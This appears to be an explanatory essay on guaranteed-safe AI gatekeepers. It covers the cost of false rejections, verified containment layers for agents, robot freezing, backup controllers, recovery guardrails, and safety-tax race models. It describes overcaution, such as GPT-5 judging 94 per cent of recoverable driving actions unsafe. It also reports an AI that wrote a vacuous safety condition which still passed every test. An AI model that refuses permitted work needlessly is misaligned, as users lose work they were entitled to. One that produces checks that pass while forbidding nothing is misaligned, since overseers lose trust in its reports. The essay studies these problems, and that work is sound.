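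A gatekeeper that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions when the permitted risk, α, was small, and it generally earned more than the averaging one. Most of the loss at small α therefore came from not knowing the machine. But knowing the list did not make up for a badly chosen limit. If every pull carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent.

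The experiment favoured the method in some respects, since the true theory was always among the candidates and the gatekeeper could calculate their probabilities exactly. In a post about the paper, one of its authors called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and noted that it assumes access to an ideal reasoner. Bengio and colleagues listed overcautiousness first among their open problems. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and they had no bound on how much this would hamper an agent.

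*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another AI's intended action and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If a policy is harmful under some interpretations but not others, the guardrail can identify the safest option, so the user gets more than a refusal.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses the loss using an idea that Bengio and colleagues had suggested. When the agent is too uncertain to act safely, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human expert. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward per step, compared with the best mentor, shrinks towards zero. It also proves that the agent's own policy will not cause any given simply describable event before a mentor has done so. The first result is the kind of limit on overcautiousness that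 was missing in 2024, but it requires a mentor who is competent and available. The agent is also idealised, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) changes the guardrail's measure to how much releasing a prediction would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with staying silent. The guardrail withholds the prediction if this increase exceeds a threshold, which the designers set conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't, so a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts for about as much as one from 10 to 50 per cent. The comparison with silence means that the guardrail need not withhold an answer merely because the situation is already dangerous. The paper says people should choose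 a separate limit on the added risk over the whole deployment, and its theorems bound the probability that training produces a system that exceeds this limit.

### Strictness in the wrong place

These arguments all assume that the over-approximation contains the unsafe set. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, citing experiments and theory, that it is difficult to specify an open-ended task without leaving a substantial gap between what the designers specified and what they intended. If the harmful shortcuts are in that gap, a planner that searches hard will tend to find its best-scoring plans there.

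If a predicate still accepts some harmful plans, making it stricter elsewhere can increase the risk. In the earlier example, ten of the ten million plans were harmful. If the designers tighten the predicate so that it rejects 99 per cent of the safe plans but still accepts all ten harmful ones, about 100,000 plans remain, and the harmful share rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Even if a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is harmful, the planner is then a hundred times as likely to choose a harmful one.

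An adversary can also make an accurate model wrong. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, for example, but those models can fail if someone tampers with the steel during manufacture. Defenders of formal methods accept this and reply that the models must cover such tampering. Designers must then decide which capabilities to assume an attacker has, and each one they add gives the gatekeeper more reasons to reject plans that are in fact safe.

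### Is a useful sound predicate feasible?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and was offered co-authorship. In 2025 he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, or that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He argued that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI think of well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether it can work, but of the dangers of general AI systems when they discuss why it matters. He also thought that plans to monitor a running system would be pointless if its designers believed they had a guarantee.

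The objection about monitoring is the weakest of these, because the monitor is there for cases in which the world model is wrong. The objection about scope is much harder to answer. Another critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks that a gatekeeper could verify.

Dickson's doubts concern the world models. Dickson accepts the comparison with structural engineers, who use models of physical forces to estimate what a bridge can bear, but argues that guaranteed-safe AI would go far beyond their methods by adding a formal specification of safety and expecting very strong proofs from it. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to make the opposite point. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better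 theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports the use of models, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for weak points in its designers' calculations. A reply to Dickson's post argues that designers should build systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify systems they have already built.

Ammann accepts a narrower scope, limiting the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, as well as chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The scope also excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since they could act in ways that the world model leaves out. Ammann argues that many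 narrow applications could still add up to broad coverage if one workflow can produce them all.

This concedes much of what Hatfield-Dodds said about scope. The remaining dispute is over how much the closed domains are worth, and for software the answer has changed since 2025. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The claim that nobody can verify non-trivial properties is no longer tenable for this kind of software. Hatfield-Dodds had allowed that AI might change the economics of secure software, but he did not regard better software security as an AI safety agenda in its own right.

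*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It argues that securing only the aspects of a system that people can define formally already removes many of the ways an AI agent could exploit it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that aims to build software for running language models, and to prove it correct with machine-checked proofs. One purpose is to prevent one customer's queries from leaking to another who shares the processor. AI does much of the proving in such projects, but nobody has to trust the AI because a separate program checks the proofs.

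### Proving the boundary

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software layer through which an AI agent acts, without using a world model or a definition of harm. It assumes nothing about the agent. The proof models the AI as an empty procedure that can return any action the layer recognises, at any time and in any order. No real AI behaves this way, so this procedure over-approximates every AI that could be connected to the layer, including one trying to escape.

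Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. They proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that no sequence of actions can make the framework break this policy. AI agents wrote the specification and the proofs. Dafny accepted all the final proofs in four runs on two example applications, and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software.

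The predicate is sound for its policy, and it is far from vacuous because an agent can do a good deal of work within its folder. The extreme assumption about the AI causes no false rejections, because the layer checks each action as it arrives and lets a well-behaved agent do everything the policy allows. The layer rejects harmless actions, such as reading a manual stored in another folder, only when the policy itself forbids them.

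The hardest part is then mostly designing the set of actions. PocketFlow's layer recognised only four kinds. Moon and Varshney note that if a layer also lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only as strong as the control over those commands, and the designer must again judge programs by what they will do. The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. A flaw in the operating system or the hardware could provide one, so they recommend running the verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox, which isolates the software from the rest of the machine.

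Moon and Varshney also found a way for the specification to fail unnoticed. In some runs, the AI that wrote the safety conditions could see the framework's code. When the template for those conditions did not fit the application, this AI left one of the relevant fields empty. The condition on that field then held whatever the agent did, so it forbade nothing. The specification still passed all three of their tests for catching poor specifications, and Dafny accepted the proof. They conclude that a further test is needed to check whether each condition ever applies to anything.

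The method covers only what an agent does at the boundary. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness and freedom from manipulation, which depend on what the AI's words mean. A verified layer could stop an agent from writing to anyone outside an approved list. To stop the agent from manipulating people on the list, the layer's designers would need a sound model of how people respond to messages, or would have to forbid all messages to them.

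## Is refusing always the safe choice?

The case for tolerating false rejections assumes that whatever replaces the rejected action is harmless. If a gatekeeper stops an agent from reading a file, the file stays unread and nobody is hurt. But if it rejects the next hour's schedule for an electricity grid, people go on using electricity and the operator needs another schedule. If the replacement is dangerous, a predicate can reject every dangerous proposal and still fail to prevent an accident.

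### The robot that stops in a crowd

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot that tries to cross a busy room by predicting where each person will walk and rejecting any path that comes too close to them. Once the room is complex enough, the robot judges every path forward unsafe, so it freezes or makes needless detours, even though there is usually a way through.

Trautman (2013) explains how this happens in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. A common method is to assume that people keep walking at their present speed and to draw an area around each predicted position to allow for error. The robot has no future measurements to correct its predictions, so the areas grow with every step it looks ahead, until they cover the floor. These planners use probabilities instead of proofs, but the areas have the same role as the over-approximation Û. *Getting Robots Unfrozen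 and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the result as a union of overly conservative predictions that blocks every movement.

More accurate predictions help only in sparse crowds. Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. People who walk towards it shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go around them all. Pedestrians get through such groups because people make room for each other. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together, and treats any combination with a near-collision as unlikely. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination. If someone doesn't make room, new measurements outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

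Trautman first tested this on video of pedestrians outside a building at ETH Zurich. In ten runs, each planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The cooperative planner's path averaged 370 pixels, the pedestrian's 378 and the non-cooperative planner's 403. The non-cooperative planner kept further from people on average, but it came closer than 13 pixels, roughly shoulder width, in two runs, compared with one for the cooperative planner. The people in the video could not react to a robot, so the test showed only whether a planner predicted the gaps they had opened for someone else.

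Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, then sent a real robot across 6 m of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. It had a tablet for a face and wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. They completed 488 runs in about three months, with an operator close by to stop the robot in an emergency. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, give these totals:

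| What the planner assumed | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| People's paths are fixed | 126 | 63% |
| People make room, and each has one known destination | 89 | 28% |
| People make room, and each may have several destinations | 108 | 19% |

All three planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. A simpler planner, which could only drive forward and discarded any speed with too high a risk of collision, was inadequate above 0.55.

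The planner that expected no help from people was thus the least safe of the three in the table. Its evasive manoeuvres were themselves a hazard, and Trautman reports a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where a robot would freeze and steers it around that zone. The paper reports over 80 per cent less freezing in challenging scenarios.

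Trautman's cooperative planner is not sound, so it cannot guarantee safety. A sound predicate must allow for a person who never steps aside, because it has to guarantee safety whatever people do. The planner can move through crowds because it relies on what people usually do instead of allowing for that case. This may be a good trade-off for a slow robot with an operator beside it.

### A gap that other drivers fill

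Unlike a robot at walking pace, a car on a motorway cannot just stand still. In the two-car example, the predicate requires a gap of 86.25 m at 30 m/s. Suppose a third car, 5 m long and travelling at the same speed, moves into the middle of the gap. The follower now has about 41 m in front of it, which is too little to satisfy the predicate, and no command can restore the missing distance at once.

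The follower can comply by slowing down, because the formula requires a shorter gap when the follower is slower than the car in front. The gap also grows while the follower brakes, because the third car keeps its speed. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s², it complies after about 1.3 seconds, when it has slowed to about 24.6 m/s and the actual and required gaps are both about 44 m. If it holds that speed, the gap is back to 86 m about eight seconds later, and another driver may then move in. In heavy traffic, the follower and the drivers behind it would have to brake repeatedly.

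In the example, this braking is also unnecessary. The follower can actually brake at 7 m/s², so any gap above about 38 m is safe, including the 41 m that the third car left. The false rejection makes a safe car slow down suddenly in fast traffic.

### A safe action must always remain

A predicate for a system that cannot simply pause has to meet a further condition. In every state that the system can reach, the predicate must accept at least one action, and that action must lead to another state where the same is true. Designers can guarantee this by finding a set V of states such that:

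- the system starts in V;
- in every state in V, the predicate accepts at least one action;
- every accepted action leads to a state in V, whatever other people or the surroundings do.

A rule that accepts only gaps of 86 m fails this test, because another driver can leave the follower with no acceptable action. The rule can pass if it also accepts braking when the gap is too short, provided nobody cuts in so close that braking cannot prevent a crash. The largest possible V is the largest safe set, which is often hard to compute.

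Enlarging the unsafe set can break the condition. In this diagram, an obstacle may appear in front of a moving car when it is too late to stop in its lane:

```
Parked --set off--> Driving --obstacle appears--> Blocked --carry on--> Crash

|

+-----pull over--> Shoulder
```

The car can stay parked or on the hard shoulder indefinitely. At first only "Crash" is in the unsafe set, so when the road ahead is blocked, the predicate rejects carrying on and accepts pulling over. Suppose the designers then add "Shoulder" to the over-approximation Û because they cannot rule out that someone is standing there. The predicate now rejects both actions. The car is still moving, so if the gatekeeper blocks every command, the car carries on and crashes. The predicate never accepted an unsafe action, but it did not prevent the crash, and if the shoulder was empty, it ruled out the one manoeuvre that would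 have.

A predicate with a longer lookahead would avoid this trap by forbidding the car to set off, which is safe but keeps the car in the car park. Adding one state to the unsafe set can therefore make every earlier state that might lead to it unacceptable too.

### Backup controllers

The usual remedy is to prepare a safe alternative in advance. In the simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks for danger and can switch control to a simple, trusted backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and then pulling up.

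In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. The system starts with one plan that is known to be safe forever, such as staying at rest, and then repeats these steps:

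1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to lasting safety. A car's plan might end at the roadside.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the system is subject to disturbances or sensor errors, the module calculates every state that could result.
4. If the plan keeps the system safe in all those states and forever after, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
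5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

The module checks only whether the backup could still recover after the main controller's command, not whether the command is sensible. The system stays safe because the stored plan is safe at the start, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. Both controllers can therefore be faulty without endangering the system, as long as the module and its model of the system are correct.

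A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. False rejections arise when either of the last two conditions fails. The 86 m rule is the same kind of check, with a backup set to brake at 4 m/s². If the backup could reliably brake at 7 m/s², the same check would accept 38 m.

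The tests were all simulations. In one, twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. For seven robots, checking a plan took a laptop about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances.

The other tests used F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions, designed for two aircraft and adapted to more. Mehmood and colleagues compared these networks on their own with the full architecture, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

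| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. The checked system was therefore less conservative in that case, and it was safer in the other two.

Computing speed may limit the method. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. A module that runs out of time falls back on the stored plan, which is safe but may keep the aircraft from reaching their destination. At the start of these tests, that plan was to fly in circles forever.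 Real aircraft run out of fuel, so circling would only give people time to intervene.

Guaranteed-safe AI also needs backups because, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept, nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. In their sketch of a self-driving car, the backup has its own smaller safety specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings, so that it still works when the main model fails. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

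### Recovery instead of refusal for AI agents

Most guardrails for language models block an output that looks dangerous and put nothing in its place. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unsafe for agents, since an agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle causes a crash. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

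ReGuard is a small language model trained in simulators. For each possible action, it estimates how close the system will come to failure if the best available recovery follows. In a driving task, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In a shopping task, it is the budget minus the total cost of the cart. If the estimate is negative, the action would make failure unavoidable, so ReGuard steps in before it is taken and chooses another.

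In the driving task, a model steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. With ReGuard choosing every action, the vehicle reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which had no special training for the task, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. A guardrail with access to the exact state of the simulation succeeded in 85.2 per cent.

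GPT-5 was also far more conservative than ReGuard. It judged 94 per cent of the actions that still left a way to recover unsafe, compared with 1 per cent for ReGuard. But ReGuard recognised only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, so it is not a sound predicate. Some of its permissiveness comes from overestimating its ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stopped the vehicle when it detected danger. This had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the guardrail intervened, as if a moving vehicle could stop instantly. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and raised the alarm too late. A check has to raise the alarm early enough for its backup to work.

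In the shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. Refusing to act would leave the cart over budget, and removing cheap items first could use up the five removals before the cart was under budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. This is weak evidence because there were so few carts.

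In the third task, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its warnings raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers had told the guardrail which manoeuvre was correct, so the task tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the manoeuvre itself.

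The method needs a simulator that reports reliably when harm occurs, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have none. Conversation is one such task. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a second model that checks a chatbot's replies and can block them, ask for new ones or redirect the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils at school. A distressed person may take a generic reply as dismissive, so a stock refusal can do harm in these settings. The paper offers no absolute guarantee, because social norms are hard to turn into exact rules and the system cannot be certain of a person's state.

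### When refusing is harmless, and what it leaves out

Some systems have a harmless default. A DNA synthesis machine that declines an order stays idle and creates no new danger. A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong approval, because a laboratory can appeal the refusal but nobody can recall an escaped pathogen. This is a good reason to let such a machine refuse whenever an order's safety is uncertain, including by enforcing a strict list of permitted sequences.

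Refusing to synthesize a DNA sequence can do harm by omission. A patient may be waiting for a gene therapy, or a laboratory may need the sequence for a vaccine during an outbreak. The synthesis machine didn't cause either disease, so a specification that covers only the harm done by its products counts every refusal as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem in their sketch of a DNA screener by also requiring it to accept beneficial sequences.

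Designers could instead include harm by omission in the unsafe set U. Refusing an urgent vaccine order would then be unsafe, and a predicate that allowed the machine to refuse everything would no longer be sound. But the vaccine might require a sequence that could also help someone make the pathogen. If the predicate can't certify either filling or refusing the order as safe, the machine has no permitted action. The synthesis company could pass such orders to a human expert as a backup, but this helps only if the expert can decide before the delay causes harm.

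## Could a stricter specification leave the world less safe?

A DNA synthesis company can refuse an order, but it cannot stop the customer from taking the order to a company with looser checks. If the order was harmless, the refusal prevented nothing. If the customer then sends all later orders to the second company, the first also loses the chance to catch a dangerous one. Critics of strict AI safety measures have a similar worry, the competitiveness objection, which has four premises:

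1. A stricter predicate costs its users more useful behaviour.
2. Some of those users can choose a less strict system.
3. Enough of them will do so to outweigh the harm that the extra strictness prevents.
4. The harm that matters is the total from all use, including use outside the predicate.

If all four premises hold, the stricter predicate leaves the world less safe, even if it is sound. Premise 4 is hard to deny, because a guarded system does not help someone injured by an unguarded one. The dispute is over how much behaviour the stricter predicate rules out, and how many people can and will switch to an unguarded system.

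### From competitiveness to the safety tax

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out an early version of the objection in 2017. He pointed out that a developer can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much the developer has to sacrifice. Ideally, safe systems would be as efficient and capable as the best that could be built by any method. He would count a safety method as a success if the share of resources it consumed fell towards zero as AI became more powerful. A gatekeeper that always reduced a system's output by 5 per cent would fail this test.

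Christiano's main reason was that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone. Without coordination, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but thought coordination would become harder as the loss grew. If a proposal forbids an AI to use some technique, developers can also tell in advance that they will lose some efficiency, but not how much.

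Researchers now call this the alignment tax or safety tax, meaning the added cost or the loss of speed or usefulness that a developer or user accepts by adopting a safety measure. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the first term to a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the EA Forum's page *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it.

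Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed-safe AI, write that people have a reason to disregard any costly safety measure, which makes approaches with a high safety tax less valuable. They argue that guaranteed-safe AI could remain competitive, but that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticised a related proposal to have AI write formally verified tools instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds called this uncompetitive because explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also called tool AI unstable, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. The first criticism supports premise 1, that strictness reduces useful behaviour.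 The second supports premise 2, because it takes only a few lines of code to create the less restricted system.

Omohundro replied that developers who use a gatekeeper can still use machine learning. This answers the objection about instability only if the robot itself rejects commands that come without a proof, since a robot with no gatekeeper will still carry out the loop's commands.

### Which costs drive users away?

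Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delays before release. He measures lost performance by the extra computing power needed to restore it. If a gatekeeper rejects half of an AI's good proposals at random, the AI has to produce two for each one that passes, a tax of 100 per cent. If it rejects nine in ten, the tax is 900 per cent. But if the gatekeeper rejects every way of doing a task, no amount of computing power will make up the loss, and a user who needs the task done has to give up or go elsewhere.

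Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between AI services. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and reached more users. This is weak evidence for premise 3 because, as Leike notes, the products also differed in other ways.

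The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. In one comparison, people even preferred a version of InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size. But that training made the model better at what customers wanted. A gatekeeper can only withhold outputs, so its tax would be negative only if customers valued the guarantee itself.

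Many users can switch to other models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best downloadable models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, and that no single developer can control them once they spread. Someone who runs such a model can leave out the gatekeeper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to these models, with no other measures, moves the risk to places that are harder to see and govern. Its evidence includes the spread of compressed models and the use of AI services across borders. The paper concludes that restrictions need other forms of governance alongside them, which is a weaker claim than that restrictions always backfire.

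### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that each unguarded use of an AI causes harm with probability 0.01. A strict predicate reduces this to 0.000001, but 20 per cent of uses bypass it. A looser predicate reduces it to 0.0001, but only 1 per cent of uses bypass it.

If a share x of use is unguarded, the average harm per use is

0.01x + g(1 − x),

where g is the probability of harm with the predicate in place.

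| | Strict predicate | Looser predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from guarded use | 0.0000008 | 0.000099 |
| Harm from unguarded use | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Total | about 0.002 | about 0.0002 |

The strict predicate is a hundred times safer for the people who keep using it, yet the total harm is ten times higher. To find the break-even point, set the strict predicate's total equal to the looser one's:

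0.01x + 0.000001(1 − x) = 0.000199

x = 0.000198 / 0.009999 ≈ 0.0198

The strict predicate is therefore safer overall only if less than about 2 per cent of use escapes it. Even a perfect guarantee (g = 0) would raise this break-even point only from 1.98 to 1.99 per cent, because guarded use is already so safe that nearly all the remaining harm comes from use that escapes the predicate.

The result depends on how well the looser predicate works. If a powerful planner exploits its errors and raises the harm from guarded use to 0.002, the looser predicate's total harm becomes 0.00208, slightly worse than the strict one's, even with 20 per cent of use escaping the strict one. The case for strictness is therefore strongest where the AI is best at exploiting mistakes.

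The calculation also assumes that everyone who leaves would cause harm at the same rate. People who intend harm may go around either predicate, in which case they add equally to both totals and don't count against the stricter one. Others may drop the task. Suppose the strict predicate drives away twenty of every hundred uses, but nineteen of those are abandoned and only one moves to an unguarded system. The expected harm is then about 0.010 per hundred uses, compared with 0.020 for the looser predicate, so the strict predicate is safer, although nineteen tasks go undone.

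A falsely rejected action is safe by definition, so someone who goes elsewhere only to carry it out causes no harm. The objection holds only if people take other, riskier work with them, or if the unguarded AI does something different from what they asked. People may well move all their work, since one system is more convenient than two. But a company that sends a few rejected jobs to a human expert and keeps everything else behind the gatekeeper adds little to the total risk.

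Real estimates would require measuring both harm and lost usefulness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring how much performance a safer design loses in settings as close as possible to its real use. That would test premise 1, but counting how many users leave would also require tracking what they do next.

### A race between hostile teams

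Competition may weaken safety before any customer has a choice to make. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, total safety.
- The team with the highest c − s wins.
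- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. Since it wins with probability 1/n, this costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

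s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. Below that point, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
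|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, total safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A less conservative method that achieved the same safety but lowered the score by only half a unit would have the same effect as doubling µ. For two hostile teams that knew nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 per cent to zero. Reducing the safety tax would make the race safer by changing what the teams choose, even though the guarantee itself was no stronger.

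Too much caution can also make disaster slightly more likely. Suppose µ = 1 and one of two teams keeps its safety level at 0.5, while the other cares only about preventing disaster, whoever wins. If the careful team chooses a safety level s of at least 0.5, it wins with probability (1.5 − s)²/2. Matching its rival gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Total safety lowers this to 43.8 per cent, but the careful team then wins only one race in eight. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.83, which lets it win two races in nine and lowers the chance of disaster to 42.6 per cent. Total safety is still much better than matching the rival.

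The model assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that a team can adjust safety by any amount, whereas a developer may find that a proof either succeeds or fails.

### When better performance makes safety harder

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat both safety and performance as things that developers buy with computing power. If a developer spends an amount Y on performance and Z on safety, it gets

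performance p = BYᵝ

safety s = AZᵅ/pᶿ

Here A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with spending. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of no disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

The parameter θ measures the safety tax. If it is positive, better performance makes safety more expensive. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. They expect a car that drives on city streets as well as motorways to need more safety spending than one that drives only on motorways, if both are to be equally safe. A predicate that kept the car on motorways would avoid this expense, but the car couldn't be used in cities. If θ is zero or negative, as it might be when customers buy only safe products, there is little or no conflict between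 performance and safety.

With a high safety tax θ, developers can spend more on safety and still become more dangerous. When the developers are identical, the model predicts that more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. If α = β = 0.5, that threshold is 1. If a developer then quadruples its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding disaster halve at θ = 2 and double at θ = 0. Starting from odds of 9 to 1 (90 per cent), they fall to 4.5 to 1 (about 82 per cent) in the first case and rise to 18 to 1 (about 95 per cent) in the second.

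In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. A developer that adopts a strict predicate alone therefore does little to lower the combined risk if another developer remains much riskier. If nine developers each have a one-in-a-million risk of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 1 per cent risk, the combined risk is just over 1 per cent.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy can intensify the race and make disaster more likely. A developer with a commanding lead can therefore accept a strict predicate more easily than one that is slightly ahead. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria numerically. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the market, so it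 does not cover a new company that attracts users by offering a system without the predicate.

Competing firms do not always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing AI that is safe below a certain level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. A firm that exceeds this level risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, and faster progress in safety favours restraint. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), high risk rules out perpetual racing in this model, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

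In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities makes everyone safer. The results probably differ because their teams choose once, so a team can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly, and each needs to see whether the other is still holding back. Developers who want to adopt a strict predicate together are probably in the same situation as these firms, since each can abandon it later.

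### Spreading the cost over many systems

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the safety tax by arguing that guaranteed-safe AI may spread its costs across many systems. A developer who relies on thorough testing has to pay for it again with every new system, and is tempted to test less thoroughly. A good specification and a scalable verification method could be reused, so each new system would cost much less to verify. Suppose the specification and method cost £100 million and each verification costs £1 million. The total for one system would be £101 million, but for twenty systems it would be £6 million each.

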